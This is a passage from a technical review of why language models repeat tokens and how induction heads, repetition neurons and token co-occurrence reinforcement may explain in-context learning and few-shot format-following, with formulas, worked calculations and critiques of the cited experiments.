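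A defender of the token account could reply that the sparing rule protected only phrases that ended in the same two tokens. In "Apple logo was red" and "Apple juice looks red", "Apple" and "red" recur together, but the endings "was red" and "looks red" differ, so the rule would not have protected them. The damage may therefore have removed many of the examples from which a model learns distant reinforcement.

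The other reply is that the random replacements teach a model to rely less on patterns, because a random token appears where a pattern should continue. Chen and colleagues chose the method because it makes models unlearn patterns. The experiment shows that such training can weaken in-context learning, but it is less direct evidence about how the ability arose. The relative drop in in-context learning was also smaller in the larger models, at about 38% for the largest and 52% for GPT-2 Medium.

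Literal repetition seems too narrow to explain the training signal. Pairs like "among Palestine" and "in Gaza", which share no words, also seem to matter. To cover them, the theory has to include links between kinds of words.

### What co-occurrence can do without word order

Links of this broader sort can go surprisingly far. Wibisono and Wang (2024), in *From Unstructured Data to In-Context Learning*, studied a continuous bag-of-words model, a much simpler design than a transformer. It predicts a missing word from all the other words in a sentence and ignores their order. Each word $w$ has two vectors, $u_w$ and $v_w$, and the probability of word $k$ in a sentence of $I$ words is

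$$p(x_i = k \mid \text{the other words}) \propto \exp\left(u_k^\top \frac{1}{I-1}\sum_{j \neq i} v_{x_j}\right).$$

Suppose every training sentence contains one country, its capital and some filler words. Given "Japan Tokyo France Paris Kenya", the trained model should answer "Nairobi". Wibisono and Wang proved that it does, provided the prompt is short enough. With $K$ countries, sentences of $S$ words and an unlimited supply of filler words, $\ell$ demonstrations work if and only if

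$$2\ell + 1 < \frac{K(S-1)^2}{(S-2)^2}.$$

For 10 countries and sentences of eight words, the right-hand side is about 13.6, so the model succeeds with six demonstrations and fails with seven. The proof assumes a simplified loss. With the usual loss, accuracy was zero when every sentence contained exactly one pair, but almost perfect when half the sentences contained no pair.

This model gets worse with more examples because it can predict the answer without them, and the extra words weaken the prediction. "Kenya" and "Nairobi" appeared in the same sentences in training, so "Kenya" alone makes "Nairobi" probable. Examples become useful when a country has two possible answers, such as its capital and its currency. If capitals also appeared in sentences with other capitals in training, then "Tokyo" and "Paris" make "Nairobi" more probable than the Kenyan shilling.

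This co-occurrence differs from the kind Yan and colleagues measured. "Nairobi" doesn't appear in the prompt, so the link must be learned from the training text and stored in the model's weights. The theorem supports the idea that associations can select a task, but it doesn't show that repeated tokens in a prompt can do so.

It also doesn't show that transformers work this way, as Wibisono and Wang point out, and one of their own experiments gives reason to doubt that they do. They wrote synthetic sentences in which capitals could appear anywhere relative to their countries, while each country's Olympic code always came directly after its name. With one demonstration, the bag-of-words model named 81% of capitals correctly and a five-layer transformer named none. The transformer never exceeded 34% on capitals with up to five demonstrations, but it scored between 77% and 100% on the codes,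 so it evidently relied on word order.

Some tasks require information about token order. Suppose the rule is to repeat the first of three tokens, so that "a b c" leads to "a" and "b a c" leads to "b". In a one-layer transformer without positional information, the output depends on which token is last but not on the order of the other two, so it is the same for both prompts. This transformer reached 30% accuracy. A five-layer transformer without explicit positions reached 89%, because later layers can recover some of the order, and models with positional information reached 100%. A preference for repeated tokens can narrow the answer to tokens in the prompt, but choosing the right one requires their order.

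Even with positions, the models kept following the pattern from training. Models trained only on sequences like "a b a c d c e f e" were given "a b b c d d e f". The demonstrations in this prompt repeat the second token of each pair, so the next token should be "f", but the models produced "e", repeating the first token as in their training text.

### Do loops come from the data or from the network?

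Researchers disagree about whether models learn to loop from their training text or loop because of something in the trained network.

Li and colleagues attribute the preference to repetition in the training text. They sorted the passages in each of five datasets by how many word pairs repeat within a passage, split each dataset into six parts and trained a GPT-2 model on each part. Models trained on more repetitive text wrote more repetitive text, and they amplified the repetition more than tenfold.

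A second experiment blocked attention to many of the repeated word sequences during training. On Wikitext-103, the share of repeated word pairs in the model's output fell from 47.05% to 9.78%. Blocking the same number of random tokens reduced it to only 38.33%. In human text, the share was 3.56%.

This is strong evidence that learning from repeats causes much of the looping in these small models. However, blocking repeated tokens also raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 21.98 to 28.26, compared with 23.50 when random tokens were blocked. This agrees with the pretraining test on 267-million-parameter models, where a model that couldn't use repeats also predicted ordinary text less well.

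The tenfold amplification still needs an explanation, since the training text contains far less repetition than the output. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* proposes imperfect learning as an explanation. OpenThinker3-1.5B (2025), the student, learned from text written by a larger teacher model, QwQ-32B. On competition mathematics problems with greedy decoding, the student looped in 30% of its answers and the teacher in 4%. If the student had learned the teacher's behaviour perfectly, it would not loop so much more often than the teacher.

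For example, suppose the teacher takes the correct next step with probability 0.7 and restates an earlier fact with probability 0.3. The student can't tell the correct step from four wrong ones, so it splits the 0.7 evenly, giving each of the five steps 0.14. It easily learns to restate the fact, so that option keeps its probability of 0.3. Greedy decoding then picks the restatement every time, and self-reinforcement makes the loop harder to leave.

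A comparison of existing models also suggests that training data does not fully explain why models favour repeated tokens. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, started 17 models from 96 random pairs of tokens. At each step, the model saw only the last two tokens and added the most probable next one. A single token ended up repeating forever in 43% of runs for Pythia-160M and 5% for GPT-Neo-125M, two transformers of similar size trained on the same collection of text, the Pile.

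Something other than the text and the number of parameters must account for the gap, though the models also differ in other ways, such as their training schedules. The measure is weak evidence about few-shot prompts, because in four of six models the effect vanished once the model had 16 tokens of context. As Vera Zúñiga acknowledges, comparing finished models can't refute an experiment that changed the training.

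Researchers have not found one part of the network responsible for all repetition. Mahaut and Franzon conclude that several mechanisms can produce it. *Repetition Neurons* (2024) finds that the neurons tied to repetition correspond to copying heads in Gemma-2B, but not clearly in Pythia or LLaMA.

The two sides are more compatible than they seem. Training text explains why reusing words is useful at all, but not why one model gets stuck repeating them and another, trained on the same text, does not.

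### How repeated pairs build copying heads

Recent work connects the two sides through induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and promote the token that followed it. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, asked what kind of text makes a model develop them. They generated training text from the word-pair statistics of web pages and controlled two properties:

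- **Frequency** is the share of positions at which a token A returns after an earlier "A B".
- **Reliability** is the probability that B follows A again when A returns.

Researchers trained 60 two-layer models on text with different combinations of frequency (how often a chance to copy comes up) and reliability (how often copying gives the right answer). Induction heads formed when frequency was 0.1 and reliability was 0.9, but not when the values were swapped. Reliability therefore matters more than frequency, since both texts contain the same number of repeated pairs (0.1 × 0.9 = 0.9 × 0.1).

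Repeated pairs were necessary for induction heads to form, but not sufficient. When neighbouring tokens in the underlying text did not depend on each other, induction heads did not form by the main measure, even when both properties were at 0.9, although other measures showed partial copying.

Repeating whole documents in the training set can instead weaken copying. *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022) reports that small models trained on 50% repeated data could become much worse at copying a paragraph that appeared several times in their context. This is likely because a model can memorise a document it sees often enough, and then relies less on the context to predict it.

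Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, estimated which training samples contributed most to induction heads in Pythia models of 14 to 160 million parameters trained on natural text. The top samples included XML, LaTeX, database rows and even meaningless strings of repeated characters. Duplicating the most influential samples made the heads form sooner, and removing them delayed the heads, while the same changes to random samples had little effect. The heads eventually reached similar strength in either case, so these samples mainly affected how soon the heads formed.

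In-context learning rose and fell with the heads, and Chen, Luo and Pan present this as causal evidence of a link. But they measured in-context learning only by the token-loss difference, which in their work is how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the first 50. Repetitive samples could improve that score through other parts of the model, and the researchers accept that hidden factors remain possible. A model can also improve its score just by reusing topic words from earlier in an article, without getting better at following demonstrations.

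## Which parts of the model carry the repetition effect?

An induction head promotes the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one, but it depends on information from another attention head. When a transformer starts to process a text, each position holds only its own token and its place in the sequence. If the text contains "is red", the other head first has to add to the position of "red" the information that "is" came before it. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes the two heads as a circuit. This circuit is an obvious candidate for the mechanism behind token co-occurrence reinforcement, because it makes "red" more probable after "is" whenever "is red" has appeared before.

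### The induction circuit, step by step

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of AI models, illustrates the circuit with the sequence A B C A B. The next token should be C, and the circuit predicts it in three steps:

1. In an early layer, a previous-token head at each position attends to the position just before it and copies that token into the residual stream. Position 3 then holds C together with a record that B came before it.
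2. In a later layer, the induction head at position 5 compares the current token, B, with the records at all earlier positions. The record at position 3 matches.
3. The induction head attends to position 3, collects C and adds it to the residual stream. This raises the probability that the model gives to C.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | A | B | C | A | B |
| Record of the token before | none | A | B | C | A |

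The circuit works for any pair of tokens because the induction head compares tokens instead of using a stored list of pairs. It can therefore handle the random strings in the reinforcement experiments, which were not in any model's training data.

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, reduced the circuit to its essentials. Their two-layer transformer read a list of items with labels, then one of the items again, and had to give its label. In their simplified design, the induction head at position $i$ gives position $j$ the score

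$$s_{ij} = \beta\, x_i^\top r_j.$$

Here $x_i$ is the vector for the current token, $r_j$ is the record that the first head wrote at position $j$, and $\beta$ is a learned number. When the first head works well, $r_j$ is close to $x_{j-1}$, the vector for the token just before position $j$. The vectors for different tokens are nearly perpendicular, so the score is close to zero unless the current token matches the token at position $j-1$.

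Muşat and colleagues proved that, under idealised conditions, training can adjust only 19 independent numbers in this model, however large it is. Only three of them grew large in practice, and they correspond to the three steps above. When the model could learn only those three, the circuit formed slightly sooner, so the three steps are enough for a simple recall task. Large language models have many more heads, and multilayer perceptrons between them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes their version of the mechanism as more complex but based on the same principle.

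### How researchers find induction heads

A large model has hundreds or thousands of attention heads, and researchers usually pick out the induction heads with a prefix-matching score. Olsson and colleagues computed it as follows:

1. Draw 25 random tokens, leaving out the most common and the least common ones.
2. Write the sequence out four times, with a marker for the start of the text in front.
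3. Run the model and record how much attention the head pays from every position to every earlier one.
4. Average the weights that go to the right places, meaning the positions just after earlier occurrences of the current token.
5. Repeat this for 10 random sequences and average the results.

Let $A_{ij}$ be the attention weight from position $i$ to position $j$, and let $M$ be the set of pairs in which $j$ comes directly after an earlier occurrence of the token at $i$. The score for one sequence is

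$$\mathrm{PM} = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{(i,j)\in M} A_{ij}.$$

In the sequence A B C A B C, the second A should attend to the first B, the second B to the first C, and the second C to the second A. If a head gives these positions weights of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, its score is the average, 0.8. A head that spreads its attention evenly over a long sequence scores close to zero.

The prefix-matching score measures only where a head attends, so Olsson and colleagues also required an induction head to raise the probability of the token it attends to, which they measured separately. Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) dropped this second requirement in *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, citing earlier evidence that nearly all heads copy to some degree. They ranked the 1,024 heads of LLaMA-3.1-8B (2024) by prefix matching alone and treated the top 31 as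 induction heads.

Published descriptions of the score are easy to misread. Doan and colleagues define it first by attention to earlier copies of the token that comes next, and then by attention to the previous occurrence of the current token, but these definitions describe different heads. At the end of A B C A B, an induction head, which fits the first definition, attends to C, while a head that fits the second attends to the first B. *Repetition Neurons* calls the second kind a self-finding head, and it would not by itself supply the next token.

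### Stopping tokens from attending to their predecessors

Yan and colleagues ran an experiment that bears directly on the first step of the circuit, though they did not present it as a test of induction heads. In one example, with "fif" and "ute" as the kept tokens, they found that each token attended strongly to the one just before it. They then repeated the successive reinforcement experiment on LLaMA-65B (2023) with an attention mask that stopped every token from attending to its predecessor, and reinforcement fell to about a tenth of its normal strength.

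The induction circuit explains this well. Suppose "is red" has appeared several times and the model has just read "is" again. The induction head needs a position that records "is" as the previous word, but the mask stops the position of "red" from getting that information directly from "is". The information can't reach "red" indirectly either, because a position receives information only from itself and earlier positions, and no position before "is" contains any information about it.

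The mask affects every head, including heads that use the previous token for other purposes, so part of the drop may come from general damage to the model. Yan and colleagues do not report a comparison that blocks a different position, such as the one two tokens back. General damage is less of a concern with random strings, which contain no grammar for the mask to disrupt, but the comparison would have been easy to run.

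Distant reinforcement is harder to explain. In "Apple there was red" and "Apple logo under red", the token just before each "red" matches nothing earlier, so the basic circuit has nothing to promote. Yet separated tokens still reinforced each other in the random-token experiments.

One possible explanation is simpler copying. Olsson and colleagues mention basic copying heads, which exist even in one-layer models. Such a head could make "red" more probable just because "red" keeps appearing, as happened with tokens kept on their own.

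But basic copying does not require a token to attend to its predecessor, so the mask should have left it intact. If successive reinforcement normally reaches about 0.4, a tenfold drop leaves about 0.04, well below the 0.2 for separated tokens. Basic copying can therefore explain most of the effect for separated tokens only if the mask damaged basic copying too.

Yan and colleagues suggest that information travels through the text as each token attends to the one before it. Over several layers, "Apple" could pass from position to position until it reached the token just before "red". An induction head could then match on "Apple", since the definition by Olsson and colleagues allows a head to match on recent tokens as well as the current one. But a chain should get weaker with each step, and the experiment found little effect of distance. Yan and colleagues applied the mask only to adjacent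 pairs, and applying it to separated pairs would show whether they depend on such a chain.

### Why would more copies help?

The induction circuit needs only one earlier match, so it isn't obvious why twenty should work better. A head's attention weights sum to one, so twenty matches can't each receive as much weight as a single match would. A simple calculation shows when extra copies help.

Suppose a head gives every matching position a score of $s$ and every other position a score of zero. The context has a prefix of $P$ unrelated tokens, followed by $n$ copies of a string with $L$ tokens. Each copy contains one match. Leaving out the unfinished copy at the end, the share of attention that goes to the matches is

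$$w_n = \frac{n e^s}{n e^s + n(L-1) + P}.$$

Without a prefix, $P$ is zero and $n$ cancels out, so the matches get the same share of attention after one copy as after twenty. This is because every copy adds non-matching tokens along with its match. With a prefix, the share rises with each copy and then levels off, because the number of matches grows while the prefix stays the same length.

To turn attention into probability, suppose the head adds $15 w_n$ to the score of the repeated token, while the other 31,999 tokens in the vocabulary keep a score of zero. The table uses a prefix of 100 tokens, strings of 10 tokens and $e^s = 50$, all of which are made-up values.

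| Earlier copies | Share of attention on the matches | Probability of the repeated token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 0.003 |
| 2 | 46% | 0.03 |
| 5 | 63% | 0.29 |
| 10 | 72% | 0.62 |
| 20 | 78% | 0.79 |

A token's probability depends exponentially on its score, so a moderate gain in attention can produce a large gain in probability. The result resembles the measured curves, which rise with the number of copies and then flatten. A single induction head can thus produce self-reinforcement without counting the copies. In this calculation, the probability rises because repeated text takes attention away from the rest of the context.

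The explanation predicts that the rise depends on the length of the prefix before the repeated strings. Yan and colleagues used a random prefix, so their experiments meet the condition for a rise. In the simplified model, removing the prefix gives the token a probability of about 0.91 after the first copy and no increase after that. Real heads will not match the model exactly, but if the length of the prefix made no difference to the curve, something else would have to cause the rise.

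The calculation also assumes that the same token always follows the matching token. If "Answer:" comes before "True" half the time and "False" the other half, the head divides its attention between them and promotes both.

### Neurons that respond to repetition

Some parts of the model respond more strongly as repetition goes on. A neuron here is a single number that a multilayer perceptron computes at each position. In *Repetition Neurons*, Hiraoka and Inui searched for neurons that become more active when a model starts repeating itself. They used Gemma-2B, LLaMA-3.2-3B and the Japanese model LLM-jp-3-1.8B (all 2024), and Pythia-2.8B (2023).

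They collected 1,000 texts with loops from each model. A text counted as a loop if the same ten tokens appeared three times at equal intervals within 100 tokens. They took the start of the loop to be the point where the repeated passage appears for the second time. For each neuron $n$, they compared its average activation over the 30 tokens before that point, $a_n$, with its average over the 30 tokens from that point on, $\bar{a}_n$:

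$$\Delta_n = \bar{a}_n - a_n.$$

The neurons with the largest differences are the repetition neurons. Only a few stood out. In all four models, the last layer contained the most, and the middle layers contained a second, smaller group. In Gemma-2B, the activations of the top four repetition neurons kept rising as the repetition continued.

A neuron could be active during loops without helping to cause them, so Hiraoka and Inui also took 100 new looping texts from each model and set the repetition neurons to zero from the point where the loop began. This removed up to 25% of the loops, or 35% with the best settings, and was more effective than switching off random neurons. The models' predictions of ordinary English text got only moderately worse, except in the Japanese model.

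In one example, Gemma-2B was listing the features of a home ("The closet? The storage? The garage?") and got stuck repeating "The driveway?". With 600 repetition neurons turned off, it stopped listing and began to write ordinary sentences. Before it got stuck, the text had been repeating a template with a new word each time. This resembles a few-shot prompt more than an exact loop does. Hiraoka and Inui suggest that some neurons help copy the template and others help copy the word.

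Switching the neurons on had the opposite effect. When the researchers added 1.0 to the activations while the models were writing texts that had not looped before, more of the texts began to repeat. Gemma-2B once finished the sentence it was writing and then copied sentences from before the intervention. But switching on random neurons also caused many loops, and activating hundreds of repetition neurons severely damaged two of the models. The experiments that switch neurons off are better evidence, because a disturbed model may be more likely to repeat itself whichever neurons are switched on.

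Hiraoka and Inui attribute about 30% of the repetition to these neurons and ask what causes the other 70%. A neuron also can't retrieve an earlier word, since only attention heads move information between positions. Neurons in the middle layers could affect later heads, but those in the last layer can only adjust the model's output using information that the heads have already collected.

*Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective*, by Yao, Yang and colleagues, reports similar effects using a different tool, the sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations down into features that are easier to interpret. Stimulating some of these features caused repetition, and deactivating them reduced it.

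### Do the same neurons help with demonstrations?

Doan and colleagues tested whether repetition neurons also matter for in-context learning. They gave LLaMA-3.1-8B ten demonstrations of a simple classification task. In one version, strings with a repeated pattern, such as "X H X H", had the label "Foo", and all others had "Bar". Other versions used different letter patterns or pairs of words, such as a fruit followed by an animal.

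The researchers removed 250 repetition neurons at a time from different parts of the model. Removing them from the middle layers reduced loops in generated text and lowered the model's accuracy in labelling pattern examples by only 2 to 7 percentage points. Removing them from the last fifth of the layers cut loops by up to 40% but lowered accuracy by 38 to 68 points.

Some of the apparently severe loss of ability in the second result may be a change in preference, because accuracy on the examples without a pattern went up. A model that has become more inclined to answer "Bar" would show both changes, even if it could still tell the two classes apart. Doan and colleagues themselves describe the model as less biased toward finding a pattern.

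Results on ordinary tasks are mixed. In sentiment classification with five demonstrations, removing the late neurons lowered the F1 score (a measure that reflects both false positives and false negatives) from 0.889 to 0.857. With no demonstrations, removing them hardly changed the score, which suggests that the neurons help the model use demonstrations.

In translation, however, removing the late neurons did more harm without demonstrations than with them. The score for Czech to English on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation, fell by 12.0 points without demonstrations and by only 4.0 points with five. The pattern was the same for German but reversed for Chinese. If the neurons served mainly to pick up patterns from demonstrations, removing them should do little harm when there are none, so they probably have a more general role in producing output.

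Doan and colleagues propose that induction heads detect a pattern and then activate the repetition neurons, which strengthen the copying. Their main evidence is that removing both groups did more damage than removing either one alone. The survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) presents this account as a finding. But if the neurons depended entirely on the heads, completely removing the heads would already disable them, and removing the neurons too would add little damage. The extra damage suggests that the two groups contribute partly independently, or that each removal only partly interrupted the process. A more direct test would remove the heads and check whether the neurons stop responding to repetition.

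Loops are hard to control precisely by removing induction heads. Removing the top 3% of these heads sharply reduced repetition in generated text but also severely lowered few-shot accuracy, and removing more brought some of the repetition back. Removing random heads also reduced repetition somewhat. Many heads therefore seem to contribute to loops, including some that score poorly on prefix matching.

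### Two kinds of repetition

Mahaut and Franzon offer a reason why loops are so hard to trace to one set of heads. They compared Pythia models' natural loops with loops induced by two copies of a passage. The models wrote the same text in both cases but seemed to produce it in different ways.

When the prompt contained two copies, a small number of attention heads produced most of the repetition, and these heads became more specialised during training. This fits the induction circuit. Repetition after natural text appeared much earlier in training and involved heads across the whole network. These heads attended unusually strongly to tokens that carry little information, such as newlines. Mahaut and Franzon suggest that the model defaults to repetition when it finds nothing useful in the context.

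The two kinds of repetition also responded differently to random sampling. In one case, the natural prompt was the film download title "Justice League Doom Movie 720p HD Free Download". With greedy decoding, the model then repeated a similar title for "Mortal Kombat: Legacy", but with a little randomness it repeated a Justice League title instead. When the prompt already repeated the Mortal Kombat title, the model reproduced it exactly at every level of randomness shown. Across the dataset, sampling changed the repeated text more after natural prompts than in induced loops whose prompts held several copies.

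The separation isn't complete. In the smallest model (70 million parameters), the same two heads dominated in both settings. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the two kinds became more alike as the loop went on, perhaps because a long natural loop eventually fills the context with copies. The results for the largest model (6.9 billion parameters) are less certain because the researchers ran it at reduced precision.

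The settings also differ in what comes before the loop. A natural loop follows other text, which gives the heads more places to attend to, while the induced loop has nothing before it. This difference could partly explain why attention is more scattered in natural loops. Placing unrelated text before the two copies would make the comparison fairer.

If the distinction holds, loops and in-context learning are different phenomena, and evidence about one doesn't automatically apply to the other. Yan and colleagues put the repetition into the prompt in their reinforcement experiments, so those experiments concern the induced kind. Few-shot prompts are also of this kind, because "Answer:" and a label recur only where the user wrote them. The loops that models produce during free writing are weaker evidence about how demonstrations work. Mahaut and Franzon call their induced setting in-context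 learning, but their prompts required only exact copying and contained no task.

Repetition neurons suggest that repetition and in-context learning share some machinery. Hiraoka and Inui's method finds these neurons using repetitive loops in text that models generated freely, yet removing the late-layer ones from LLaMA-3.1-8B also changed how the model used demonstrations. Removing the middle-layer ones reduced loops while reducing few-shot performance only slightly, which shows that the overlap is partial.

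Model size gives another reason to distinguish token reinforcement from natural loops. Larger LLaMA models showed stronger token reinforcement, so if the same effect caused natural loops, larger models should also loop more. In Mahaut and Franzon's tests, however, the smallest Pythia model fell into loops after 98.9% of natural prompts, and the two larger ones after about 83%. LLaMA and Pythia are different model families, so the comparison is loose, but the result fits the idea that natural loops occur when a model lacks a better continuation.

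## How could reinforcement make a model follow a format?

A language model can have the right answer to a multiple-choice question and still be marked wrong if its reply begins with "Oh, an interesting question" and the scoring program accepts only a letter. Demonstrations make the letter much more likely. Token co-occurrence reinforcement offers a simple explanation, because the prompt has already paired "Answer:" with a letter several times.

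### From "Answer:" to a letter

Yan and colleagues took their multiple-choice example from MMLU, a benchmark that covers 57 subjects. They divide each demonstration into five parts.

| Part | Example | Does it recur? |
|---|---|---|
| Question | The mean and standard deviation for 150 trials, each with a 0.76 chance of success | No |
| Option names | A. B. C. D. | Yes |
| Option contents | "114, 27.35" and three others | No |
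| Answer indicator | Answer: | Yes |
| Final answer | D | Yes, as one of four letters |

The printed answer is wrong. The mean is 114 and the standard deviation is about 5.23, so the correct option is C. The mistake doesn't affect reinforcement, because reinforcement depends on which tokens appear together, not on whether the answer is correct.

Suppose a prompt has four such demonstrations, with the final answers A, B, C and D, followed by a new question and "Answer:". The table shows how many demonstrations had each query token before each possible reply.

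| Token in the query | Type of link | A | B | C | D | Oh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The colon after "Answer" | Successive | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| "Answer" | Distant | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Each of the four option names | Distant | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Each letter has six connections and "Oh" has none, so reinforcement favours the letters as a group but leaves them tied.

The option names in the query may help a little more, since they repeat all four letters in the context. However, many tokenizers treat a letter after a space as a different token from the same letter at the start of a line, so the "D" in "D." and the "D" in "Answer: D" may not count as repetitions of the same token.

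### Masking parts of the demonstrations

Yan and colleagues tested this explanation on LLaMA-65B (2023) with 1,140 MMLU questions, 20 from each subject. They drew new demonstrations for every question and measured the probability that the model gave to the four letters after the final "Answer:". They left the query alone and changed the demonstrations in three ways:

- They replaced the questions and option contents with the same number of random tokens.
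- They replaced the option names with a randomly chosen alternative, such as "I., II., III., IV." or "1., 2., 3., 4."
- They replaced "Answer:" with "Solution", "Reply", "Response", "Result" or "Choice", again at random.

Replacing the questions and option contents with random tokens did not reduce the probability of the four letters, but changing the option names or the answer indicator lowered it sharply.

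This is good evidence that the subject matter of the demonstrations isn't what makes the model answer with one of the four letters. But the measure counts any of the letters as a success, so it can't show whether the demonstrations help the model pick the right one.

Replacing "Answer" with "Reply" is a good test because the words mean much the same, so the change should have had little effect if the model relied only on meaning. The result for the new option names is harder to interpret. Yan and colleagues describe changing only the names, so a demonstration could list options 1 to 4 and then give "D" as the answer. Some of the drop may come from demonstrations that no longer make sense.

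### Repetition or a consistent format?

Varying the wording removes repetition, but it also makes the format inconsistent. A model that infers the kind of text in its prompt, as the Bayesian account of in-context learning proposes, should therefore show the same drop.

Suppose a model initially assigns equal probability to two kinds of text. A strict quiz always uses "Answer:" and always follows it with a letter. A loose quiz uses one of six indicators, chosen at random, and follows it with a letter only half the time. The model then reads three demonstrations that all end in letters.

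If all three demonstrations use "Answer:", the strict quiz fits them perfectly, while the loose quiz would produce this pattern with a probability of $(1/6 \times 1/2)^3$, or 1 in 1,728. The model therefore assigns a probability close to 1 to the strict quiz, and so to a letter after the next "Answer:". If the demonstrations use "Reply", "Result" and "Choice", the text can't be a strict quiz, so the probability of a letter falls to 0.5, even though nothing in this calculation links one token to another.

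An experiment that separates the two accounts needs a format that is regular but doesn't repeat its words, such as the days of the week. In the table, each word stands where "Answer:" normally would, directly before the letter.

| Words before the letters in three demonstrations | Word in the query | Reinforcement predicts | Task inference predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer, Answer, Answer | Answer | Letter likely | Letter likely |
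| Window, Seven, Juice | Apple | Letter less likely | Letter less likely |
| Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday | Thursday | Letter less likely | Letter likely |

The option names and line breaks would stay the same in all three prompts, so they would support the letters equally. If the days did no better than the unrelated words, that would count against the inference account. If they did as well as "Answer", the indicator would not need to be repeated literally. A defender of reinforcement could still attribute that result to links between related words, and putting the days in a random order would help to test this explanation.

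The replacement words should also be about as common as the originals. *Illusion or Algorithm?* found that models are worse at repeating patterns of rare tokens, and treats this as refuting Olsson and colleagues' claim that models with induction heads complete a pattern whatever its tokens are. Swapping "Answer" for a rarer word could therefore weaken the effect for a reason unrelated to consistency.

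*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) shows how to separate a rule from its tokens in a simpler task. Every example has three tokens, and the third repeats either the first ("cat sun cat") or the second ("cat sun sun"). In some pairs of prompts, the rule stays the same while the tokens in the query swap places. In others, the final tokens stay the same but play different roles. The examples remain consistent because the wording doesn't need to vary at random. The same approach would suit answer formats.

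### Learning to write "Let's think step by step"

Some formats require a whole phrase. Yan and colleagues built demonstrations from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. Each demonstration consisted of "Question:", the problem, a line break, "Let's think step by step", another line break and a worked solution. They measured how likely the model was to produce "Let's think step by step" for a new problem.

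They expected "Question:" to support the phrase through distant reinforcement and the line break to support it through successive reinforcement. To check, they replaced these parts and the text of the problem with random tokens, adding to the replacements at each step. Once they had replaced the line break, almost all the benefit of the demonstrations was gone.

On the reinforcement account, the line break matters most because it comes directly before the phrase, and adjacent pairs gained about twice as much probability as separated pairs in the random-token experiments. The earlier context is most important for predicting "Let", because after it each word of the phrase can make the next more likely.

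But line breaks come before other things too. After three demonstrations, a line break has come three times each before "Let", before the first word of a solution and, if line breaks separate the demonstrations, before "Question". A simple link from the line break can't determine which of these should come next. To predict "Let", the model also has to detect that a problem has just ended.

The line break marks that ending, so masking it damages the layout as well as the link, and both accounts again predict a drop. When researchers mask parts one after another, a part can also look important only because they have already masked others that could have served the same function. Masking each part on its own would show how much the parts overlap.

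Masking the text of the problems also made the phrase less likely, even though every problem was different. Yan and colleagues suggest that the problems have common patterns. These could be literal repeats, such as "How many", or something more general, such as all of them being arithmetic. The test can't distinguish between these possibilities.

A further test measured the probability of the worked solution itself. It rose with the number of demonstrations even when random tokens replaced the problems. However, replacing the problems made the first token of the solution much less likely.

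Averaging token probabilities over a long solution can hide a change at the start. Suppose a solution has 50 tokens, and masking the problems lowers the first token's probability from 0.6 to 0.2 while the others stay at 0.8. The average falls only from 0.796 to 0.788.

The first token of a solution may depend on the problem because it can be the name of the person in the problem. Janet's solution begins "Janet sells", and her name is also the first word of the problem. A demonstration with a readable problem therefore shows that a solution can start with that person's name. If the next problem is about Tom, the solution should start with "Tom", a name that no demonstration contains. The demonstrations share a relation between problem and solution, which a count of repeated tokens doesn't capture. This is only one possible reason for the result, but it shows why the opening of a solution is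 harder to explain by reinforcement than a stock phrase.

*Take Off the Training Wheels Progressive In-Context Learning for Effective Alignment* (2025) reports a similar difference between early and late tokens when demonstrations show a model how to respond to instructions. Adding demonstrations changed the model's predictions most at the separators, at the start of the query and at the start of the response. Later in the response, the predictions were similar with and without demonstrations. Demonstrations may therefore help largely by starting the response in the right way, after which the model relies mostly on what it has already written.

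### Adding up the connections

Format-following is an easy case for reinforcement because the connections all lead to the same token. In the letter example, all three demonstrations end in D, so any sensible way of combining the connections gives the same answer.

In the harder example, the demonstrations are A B C D, A b C E and a B C F, the query is A b C, and a plain count favours E. Yan and colleagues give no rule for combining connections of different strengths, but this example doesn't actually need one. Let $w_A$, $w_b$ and $w_C$ be the strengths of the links from the three query tokens. The totals are

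$$D = w_A + w_C, \qquad E = w_A + w_b + w_C, \qquad F = w_C.$$

E scores highest for any positive strengths, because the query exactly repeats the start of the second demonstration. An induction head that matches several tokens at once would also predict E.

To see why the missing rule matters, suppose the demonstrations are instead A b x D, A y z D, u v C E and w s C E, and the query is again A b C.

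| Way of combining the links | Total for D | Total for E | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every link counts once | 3 | 2 | D |
| Adjacent links count twice | 3 | 4 | E |

Counting adjacent links twice is reasonable given the random-token results, but the links in those experiments didn't compete. Without a rule for choosing between competing links, the theory can explain either answer after the fact, so it is hard to test on prompts whose demonstrations conflict.

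*How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) studies how separate demonstrations contribute to function vectors, the compact representations of a task that some attention heads carry. A rule for combining demonstrations in function vectors would not automatically apply to links between tokens, but the reinforcement account lacks a rule of this kind.

### How much of the benefit comes from format?

Even if reinforcement fully explained format-following, its importance for in-context learning would depend on how much of the benefit comes from format. Long, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Does In-Context Learning Really Learn?*, tried to measure this. They sorted every reply into one of three groups:

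- **Outside the label space:** the reply isn't one of the permitted answers, such as "neutral" when the choice is between positive and negative.
- **In the label space but in the wrong format:** the reply means a permitted answer, but the scoring program doesn't recognise the wording, as with "no-entailment" in place of "non-entailment".
- **Valid:** the program recognises the reply as a permitted answer, whether or not it is correct.

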